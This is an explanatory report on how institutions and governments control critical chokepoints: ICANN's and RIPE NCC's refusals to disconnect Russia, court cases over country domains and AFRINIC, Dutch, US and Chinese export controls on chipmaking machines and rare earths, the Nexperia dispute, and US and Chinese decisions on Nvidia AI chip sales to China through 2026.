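On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked ICANN to punish Russia by revoking .ru, .рф (the Cyrillic domain for Russia) and .su (a leftover from the Soviet Union). Fedorov (2022) also asked ICANN to help cancel the certificates that let browsers make secure connections to sites under those domains, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that Russian websites were spreading the propaganda that had made the war possible, and that these measures would lead users to look for reliable information elsewhere.

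ICANN's president, Göran Marby, refused two days later. Marby (2022) called ICANN an independent technical organisation. He explained that it acts on country domains when authorised parties in the country concerned request it, and that no agreed policy lets it disconnect a domain on its own initiative. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off* quotes him as saying that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority". ICANN also had no power to cancel certificates, which other organisations issue.

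The request about root servers was different, because the address in Fedorov's letter belongs to the root server that ICANN runs. ICANN could probably have stopped sending data to the copies of that server in Russia. This would have achieved little, since Russian users' queries would have gone to other copies or other operators' servers.

Removing .ru would have had far more effect, and it was technically possible. ICANN could have sent Verisign the deletion without needing NTIA's approval. But ICANN would have had to break its own policies, and the root server operators might not have published the changed root zone. John describes a "balance of terror" between ICANN and the operators, in which ICANN avoids any step that might make the operators refuse, and the operators avoid being forced to choose.

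Ukraine made the same three requests to RIPE NCC, the registry in Amsterdam that allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. In *Request from Ukrainian Government*, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw all its Russian members' right to use their addresses. RIPE NCC (2022) refused on 10 March. Its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, wrote that it had no mandate for this and could not act alone under its members' policies and Dutch law. He also doubted that it would work. Network operators decide how to route their traffic, so deleting the records would probably not have disconnected Russia at once. The deletion would also have made it harder for operators everywhere, including those who wanted to block Russian traffic, to see where traffic came from.

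Both organisations feared that one politically motivated removal would lead others to stop trusting their records. The fear was reasonable, but it also served their interests, since an organisation that disconnects one country will get more such requests. Their stronger argument was that nobody had given them the authority to decide which wars justify disconnection.

Governments have that authority over organisations on their territory, but they mostly chose not to use it. In April 2022 the US Treasury issued a general licence that exempted internet communications with Russia, including domain registration services, from many of its sanctions. RIPE NCC has to apply European Union sanctions, and the Dutch foreign ministry treats address registrations as economic resources that those sanctions can freeze. A sanctioned Russian bank therefore cannot transfer its addresses or obtain more, but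 it can keep using those it has.

### Creditors and courts

Private creditors tried to take Iran's domain, .ir. In 1996 a Hamas bombing of a bus in Jerusalem killed Ira Weinstein, an American. His family won damages in a US court against Iran, which had supported Hamas, but Iran did not pay. In 2014 the family and other victims with unpaid judgments asked a federal court in Washington to make ICANN hand over .ir, the domains of Syria and North Korea, and the three countries' internet addresses. They argued that ICANN held these assets in the United States and that whoever controlled the domains could earn money from them.

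The trial court refused in November 2014, holding that a country domain is inseparable from the services that make it work, so creditors could not seize it under local law. In *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, decided in August 2016, the federal appeals court in Washington also ruled for ICANN, but on narrower grounds. It assumed, without deciding, that creditors could seize .ir, but the law on claims against states that sponsor terrorism lets judges protect people who do not owe the debt. A forced transfer would have harmed everyone with a name under .ir, as well as ICANN, whose position depends on other countries' willingness to keep using its root. The US government had given a similar warning in support of ICANN.

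The appeals court did not decide whether a country domain is property, so another creditor could bring a similar claim, and the outcome would depend on a judge's view of the harm to others. Still, the families had to make their case in open court, and ICANN had the right to answer it before anything happened to .ir, which nobody had while NTIA held its approval power.

Courts can also disable a registry without meaning to disconnect anyone. AFRINIC, the registry for Africa's internet addresses, is a company in Mauritius. In 2021 it tried to take back more than six million addresses from Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles, alleging that Cloud Innovation had broken the terms on which it received them. Cloud Innovation sued. That July the Supreme Court of Mauritius froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts, which put its ability to pay staff in doubt. The court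 released the money in October, but the litigation continued. By 2022 AFRINIC no longer had enough directors to make valid decisions, and in September 2023 the court put it under a receiver.

An election for a new board in June 2025 collapsed amid allegations of misused proxy votes. ICANN warned that it might review whether AFRINIC still qualified as a regional registry, but it could not appoint directors or overrule the court. Members elected a board that September. Existing addresses kept working throughout because networks do not need the registry's daily permission to carry traffic, as RIPE NCC had told Ukraine. African networks suffered more from having a registry that could not govern itself for about three years.

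### Where the veto went

The 2016 handover ended NTIA's routine approval and split the agency's influence over ICANN's rules among five groups, which find it hard to act together. It transferred no power to the courts or the Treasury, which already had power over ICANN. But these two now matter more, because they are the main legal routes left for forcing ICANN to refuse or remove an entry.

Ending NTIA's approval role protected other countries more than critics on either side acknowledged. An NTIA official could once hold up a change to the root zone by doing nothing, without giving a reason. To stop one now, the US government would need a legal basis, such as a sanctions order or a court ruling, and ICANN could contest it. That protection is weakest in a sanctions case, because a Treasury order can take effect at once and American judges tend to defer to the president on national security.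 Congress could also pass a law giving the government a new role, as GAO noted in 2016. A country that fears such a step has the same imperfect workarounds as before 2016.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of the Tunis summit. Governments made the Internet Governance Forum permanent but gave no UN body authority over ICANN or the root zone. ICANN remained a Californian corporation.

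## Chipmaking machines and rare earths: Dutch, US and Chinese licences

The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are harder to copy than the root zone file. The government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, after heavy pressure from the United States. China holds a comparable position in rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons, and used it in 2025.

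### Why nobody else makes the machines

Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines on a silicon wafer. The better machines of the older type use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and is much harder to handle. A laser produces it by striking droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors.

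ASML depends on specialist suppliers for these parts. Two German firms make the optics (Zeiss) and the lasers (Trumpf), as Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* notes. A competitor would have to match both ASML and these suppliers. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the most advanced lithography equipment with the James Webb Space Telescope for complexity and precision. Rising costs have also reduced the number of companies making chip tools of every kind, because a newcomer may have to spend billions of dollars on research to win a small and unprofitable share of the market.

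China has reason to develop its own lithography machines despite the cost, but it began far behind. According to a CSIS assessment from early 2023, the leading Chinese lithography company, SMEE, was marketing only older kinds of DUV machine, which were more than fifteen years behind Dutch and Japanese ones in the chips they could produce. SMEE also relied on foreign light sources and mirrors, which became harder to obtain after the United States put the company on the Entity List in December 2022.

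### The licence that lapsed in 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML never named the buyer, but press reports identified it as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could have required a US licence if the machine had more than 25 per cent American content. The Commerce Department audited the machine and, one source told Reuters, found that it did not exceed that threshold.

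The United States could therefore only try to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. Defence officials from the two countries met several times, and in June 2019 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block it. The licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House and received an intelligence report on what could follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government normally considers a renewal within eight weeks, but it issued no new licence in that time. In January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer.

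The Netherlands could stop the sale by doing nothing, as NTIA could once have stopped a change to the root. The United States got the result it wanted, although it had no legal power over the machine. The Dutch government never had to announce a refusal, and its foreign ministry would not discuss individual cases, so nobody outside the government can tell how far the Dutch shared the American concerns and how far they gave in to pressure.

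### The understanding of 2023

In October 2022 the United States largely barred its own toolmakers from equipping China's advanced chip factories. CSIS counts 11 types of equipment on the American list for which China had no foreign substitute. But Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 per cent of the market for lithography machines, which project patterns onto wafers, and they might also have developed replacements for the American tools. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace those tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

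The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement in Washington on 27 January 2023 and did not plan to announce it, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023). Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because they had yet to settle some details. CSIS's sources said it covered advanced lithography machines and included a promise not to fill the gaps that American companies had left. The secrecy probably served to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

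That March the Dutch and Japanese governments announced new controls without naming China or mentioning an agreement with Washington. From July, Japan required licences to export 23 types of equipment to any country. The Netherlands relied partly on a European Union rule that lets member states restrict exports for public security, even if the goods are not on an internationally agreed list. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* describes both systems. From 1 September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its better immersion machines, a type of DUV machine that puts water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

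The Dutch government could also revoke a licence it had already granted. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) reports that the government had partly revoked the company's licence to ship two models of immersion machine, which affected a few customers in China.

### How American law reached Dutch machines

In 2019 the 25 per cent test kept the EUV machine outside American law, but the United States then changed the tests. Rules it published in October 2023 required a licence to sell some older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, to a limited number of advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands did not yet require licences for these models, so ASML had to apply to Washington, although it is a Dutch company and was shipping from the Netherlands.

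A year later the Dutch government took back control of the licensing decision. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) announced a licence requirement for more types of equipment from 7 September and said the government would judge applications case by case, "so this is not an export ban". ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this a technical change and said the company expected no effect on its finances. Under the US provision that ASML cited, the US requirement no longer applies once the exporting country controls the same machine itself. The Netherlands could therefore regain authority over its own exports only by restricting the machines that the US had already restricted.

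In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also covers machines containing essential components, such as chips, that nobody could produce without US technology. This test is much harder to avoid than the 2019 test, because a toolmaker can reduce the value of American parts in a machine more easily than it can find chips made without American technology.

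Washington has avoided applying the rule in full to allies. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, it usually tightens American controls first and gives the Netherlands and Japan time to follow.

### Repairs, and a bill to force the allies' hand

American and allied controls still differ most over servicing machines that China already has. Chipmakers rely on ASML for maintenance, software updates and technical support, which reduce stoppages and improve the machines' performance. In April 2024 the US was urging the Netherlands to make companies stop servicing sensitive machines they had sold to Chinese firms before the Dutch controls, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). The Dutch did not agree to a general ban. US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing equipment in Chinese factories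 that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still do so, as ChinaTalk points out.

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to end this difference. The bill would cover immersion machines going to anyone in China. It would also place wider restrictions on the factories of five named Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC), according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

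The Senate version would give US officials 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with allies, and up to 90 more under certain conditions. If an ally had still not complied, diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on that ally's companies. The House version would set a single period of 240 days and forbid officials to accept weaker allied rules, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the measure. The piece objects that the president could no longer trade a softer export rule for something else he wanted from the Dutch. Supporters see that as an advantage, because no later president could relax the controls alone.

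By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century, but Congress had not yet voted on the final text. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reports that the bill would let toolmakers service restricted machines only with American permission, a concession from earlier drafts, which banned such work outright.

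The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his focus was on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) also reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects the restrictions to speed up China's work on competing technology. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls and not impose them on each other. White House officials reportedly told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's idea. Its main sponsor in the Senate, Pete Ricketts, has ruled out changing it to protect European industry.

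ASML expects about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026 to come from China, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Tokyo Electron depends on China more, so Japan has at least as much reason to resist, though it has restricted exports of many of the same tools since 2023. China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Either company could therefore be penalised in China for breaking a contract to comply with US law.

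### What China has managed without EUV

Seven years after the licence lapsed, Chinese factories still make their most advanced chips with DUV machines. SMIC exposes each wafer several times to draw lines finer than a single exposure allows. Every extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the previous ones, so errors accumulate. Industry insiders estimate that about 40 per cent of the chips are usable, against the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers are "not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. SMIC can still make Huawei's Ascend AI chips this way.

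The refusal to sell EUV machines therefore still limits the most advanced chipmaking, while the refusals to sell DUV machines came late and piecemeal. Chinese companies bought heavily while governments negotiated, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. A ban on new sales would leave them with the DUV machines they already have. By one estimate they now have at least 340, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

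A ban on servicing ASML's machines in China could gradually reduce their output, but it might also help China learn to replace them. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran, expects that the machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Without access to ASML's parts, however, it might find repairs harder than Graphein suggests.

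Chinese toolmakers are gaining market share in fields easier than lithography. Bernstein estimates that their share of all chip-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. They lag behind in lithography. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware could find no confirmation that any factory was using SMEE's most advanced scanner in production. That scanner is only a DUV machine, so large-scale use of a Chinese EUV equivalent is presumably still years away.

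### China's rare earth licences

China has restricted its own exports partly because of this contest. In December 2024, after the United States widened its limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, China banned exports to the United States of superhard materials and of gallium, germanium and antimony, which semiconductor and defence firms use. In April 2025, as President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in powerful magnets for electric vehicles and missiles.

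In October 2025 China added five more rare earths and some processing technology to its export controls. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad from Chinese rare earths. A manufacturer outside China could need a Chinese licence to ship a product to another foreign country if those materials made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the product's value. The rule resembled American export law, but its threshold was far lower than the usual American one. China would have had difficulty enforcing the rule, since its officials cannot inspect factories abroad, but it could have refused further materials to a company that disobeyed.

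The measure did not last long enough to test this. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and in November China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States, in return, kept an extra 100 per cent tariff on hold. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months. Later that month it did the same for the ban on gallium and the other materials, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports.

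| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027; ordinary licences still required, and sales to US military users still banned |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium (April 2025) | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign goods containing Chinese ones (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

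The licence requirements still in force matter at least as much as the suspended ones. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that exporters of the seven elements still need approval case by case. Chinese officials can therefore delay exports to a particular customer without announcing a new policy, as the Dutch did with a customer of ASML.

How long this power lasts depends more on refining than on mining, because rare earths are not especially scarce but separating and processing them takes specialised techniques. CSIS put China's share of refining at 85 per cent in 2021. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) gives 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of magnet production. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) gives about 70 per cent of refining capacity. These figures may measure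 different things, so they do not establish a trend, but even the lowest leaves other countries with less than a third of the world's refining capacity.

In November Trump said the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls this too optimistic and reports that China will probably keep its dominance until at least 2030. Building refineries should still be easier than copying an EUV machine, because companies outside China already know how to refine these metals. Each Chinese threat also gives other governments a reason to subsidise refineries. China's hold on rare earths may therefore weaken sooner than the Dutch hold on EUV, though not soon enough for a manufacturer that needs dysprosium next year.

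### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. In September 2025 the United States extended the list's restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies, which threatened Nexperia.

On 30 September the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity, and that Europe might lose access to the company's production in an emergency. The next day, at the request of some of Nexperia's board members, a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.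 Wingtech later appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, complaining that the judges had decided within a day without hearing its side, according to Just Auto.

China responded with export controls on all of Nexperia's sites in China. These disrupted the company's worldwide deliveries because about 70 per cent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan that assembled and tested chips. Honda ran short of these cheap components and, according to MotorBiscuit, cut production in the United States and Canada on 27 October and stopped a plant in Mexico the next day, less than a month after the Dutch order.

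As part of a wider trade deal, China then promised to let shipments resume, and the United States suspended its rule on affiliates for a year. The Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November, calling China's steps a show of goodwill. Honda planned to return to normal production on 24 November.

But the court's measures against Wingtech stayed in place, and Nexperia split in two. Its Chinese units had stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October, and Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management. The court found signs that Nexperia's director had changed strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", as ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports.

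Both halves of Nexperia have since worked to operate independently. The Chinese units looked for other wafer suppliers and restarted the Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch half is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. China's export ban hit carmakers within weeks, but a second ban would probably do less damage once this capacity is ready. Nexperia's chips are simple enough for other factories to make, whereas China has gone seven years without a replacement for ASML's EUV machines.

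The ownership dispute has moved to Dutch and Chinese courts. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029 in a case that Wingtech brought, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million. It also let the officials it had appointed look for outside investors, as Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

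## AI chip sales to China: licences, a revenue share and Beijing's own refusals

Chinese factories have no EUV machines, so China's AI companies still want the chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. In October 2022 the United States limited which Nvidia chips they could buy. By January 2026 it had tightened those limits twice and loosened them twice. China's government has also told companies to turn down several chips that the United States was willing to let them buy.

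### Chips built to fit under a threshold

US export rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that reached 4,800 on this measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The rule included the second test because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. The H100 and the older A100 met both tests. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had the same processing speed but slower links of 400 gigabytes per second. It could sell these chips legally for about a year.

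In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own. It also set lower thresholds for chips with high performance per square millimetre of silicon. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* explains that the new rule was meant to stop designers from selling chips engineered to fall just below the old limits. Nvidia again designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just below the limit. It had a TPP of about 2,370, and the threshold for a chip of its density was 2,400.

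The H20 was more useful than its TPP suggests. Its memory was faster than the H100's, and how fast a chip runs a finished model often depends on how quickly it can fetch data from memory. BIS was therefore restricting processing power, which matters most for training models, while leaving Nvidia free to improve memory speed, which matters for running them.

### The H20 and the B30A

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. BIS notified Nvidia directly instead of publishing a new threshold. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

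In return for the licences, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from the company's AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The government demanded the same of AMD. The two companies and the government had not finalised the arrangement by that November, and it had an obvious legal weakness because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

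Nvidia had little H20 revenue to share. It sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025), while its total revenue was $57 billion. By then Chinese regulators were steering buyers away from the H20.

Nvidia had designed the B30A, a less powerful version of its newer Blackwell chips, and sent samples to some Chinese customers. The administration had hinted that it might allow sales of a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 per cent less performance, but in November 2025 a White House official confirmed that Nvidia could not sell the B30A in China. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the B30A would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip.

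### The H200 and its detour through the United States

On 8 December 2025, about a month after that refusal, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. It has the same processing speed as the H100, which the United States had kept from China since 2022, but more and faster memory.

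| Date | Decision | Chips affected | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US licence requirement, with refusal the norm | A100, H100 | 5,000; 15,800 |
| October 2023 | Same requirement extended | A800, H800 | 5,000; 15,800 |
| April 2025 | Sales stopped | H20 | 2,370 |
| July 2025 | Sales allowed again | H20 | 2,370 |
| November 2025 | Sales refused | B30A | Over twice the power of Huawei's best chip |
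| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences | H200 and AMD's MI325X | 15,800 for the H200; ceiling of 21,000 |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping | H200 and other licensed Hopper chips | 15,800 for the H200 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a new ceiling more than four times the 2022 threshold. Nvidia's best chips had improved since then, and the H200 was two generations behind the newest. American officials were now trying to keep China a certain distance behind, rather than at a fixed level.

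BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026 without first seeking public comment, and it took effect that day. To have an application judged on its merits, an exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what the company had shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and the exporter had to list any users in China and several other countries who would access the chips over a network.

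An independent American laboratory also had to test samples from each batch in the United States. The new policy covered only chips exported from the United States, and BIS would still normally refuse shipments sent directly from Taiwan to China. Nvidia therefore had to send chips from Taiwan to the United States and then on to China, which allowed inspectors to check them and customs officers to collect the 25 per cent. The government charged it as an import duty when the chips arrived from Taiwan to avoid taxing the export itself.

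By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Licensing data that a House committee released in November showed approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

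Yet on 14 July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then, American approval was no longer the main obstacle.

### Beijing's refusals

China's government began refusing American chips while the United States was still deciding how many to offer. In August 2025 regulators advised state-backed organisations and infrastructure projects against Nvidia's H20, and many cancelled their contracts. A month later the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for them (The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*).

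The H200 was harder to turn down because no Chinese chip matched it. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million by December 2025, far more than Nvidia had in stock. Chinese officials called emergency meetings and considered making buyers purchase Chinese chips in a fixed ratio to H200s, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

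In January 2026 Chinese customs told import agents that Nvidia's H200 chips could not enter the country. Later that month, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China, the government approved a first batch of several hundred thousand (The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia's H200*). In March Huang announced that Nvidia had orders from many Chinese companies and could restart production. But by May Nvidia had delivered none of the chips, because the buyers had pulled back after new guidance from Beijing.

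Chinese officials were cautious partly because they wanted companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. They reportedly told companies to buy the H200 only when they had to. The American charge also annoyed them, according to Outlook Business' *China Tears Down Its Wall on Nvidia's H200 AI Chips*. To make the charge legally possible, the chips were routed through the United States, which gave officials a security argument too, since a hidden vulnerability could in theory be added there.

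Nvidia had made this suspicion worse by developing optional software that estimates a chip's location. The company denied that the software could shut chips down or send users' data to others. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the Cyberspace Administration still asked whether the software amounted to a back door.

By summer Beijing had decided to ration H200s. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training models, but that they wanted the companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. In August the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences, but each company had to keep outside mainland China most of the chips the US allowed it to buy, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import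 licenses*.

In November two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. An eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 on China's unofficial market in late 2025, or about $37,500 per chip. Even at half that price, 600,000 chips would be worth more than $11 billion. For the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the stored chips as sales, or the sources may have overstated the number.

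Even those sales were more than Nvidia had planned for. Its forecast for the quarter, issued in August, included no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

Beijing exerts much of its control through private guidance, which can change within weeks and leaves companies with no published decision to challenge. A Chinese company that wants H200s needs approval from both the US and Chinese governments, and for most of 2026 Chinese approval was harder to get.

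The seller can also refuse. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. American politicians were then pressing Nvidia over chips that might have reached China illegally, which probably made the business less attractive.

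### Who decides in Washington

The Commerce Department issues chip licences through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but it shares decisions about who goes on the Entity List with other departments on the End-User Review Committee. Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members, according to BIS, are Defense, Energy, State and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Two cases show how widely these departments can disagree.

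Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips. In 2024 American investigators began looking into whether it had diverted chips to China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls.

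On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*.

Ten days later Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One was a Singaporean unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips (Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). The listing took effect immediately, 17 months after Nvidia had voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed.

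The listing may also have left a gap. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, pointed out that Commerce had not applied Footnote 4, a special version of the foreign direct product rule, to the seven companies. He argued that without that rule the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

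Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answers part of McGuire's objection well. Another version of the rule already puts the most advanced chips under US law wherever TSMC makes them, and Megaspeed's listing means BIS will normally refuse a licence for them. The objection still holds for slower foreign-made chips that no other version of the rule covers.

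Commerce has not explained why it waited. A person familiar with the BIS investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The delay also fits a wider pause. Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) calculates that BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Commerce held back export-control actions affecting China and added no one to the list until it named Megaspeed and the other six companies.

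The pause protected much larger companies. In March 2025 BIS had listed 80 organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and six subsidiaries of Inspur, China's largest server maker. Later that year an interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies as security risks. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the administration had still not listed them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

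Advanced chips for China already need a licence, but blacklisting DeepSeek would extend that requirement to ordinary servers, software and anything else subject to the EAR. It would also make refusal of an H200 licence almost certain. That July, the American committee wanted DeepSeek on the blacklist, while Chinese officials were telling the company it could apply for H200s.

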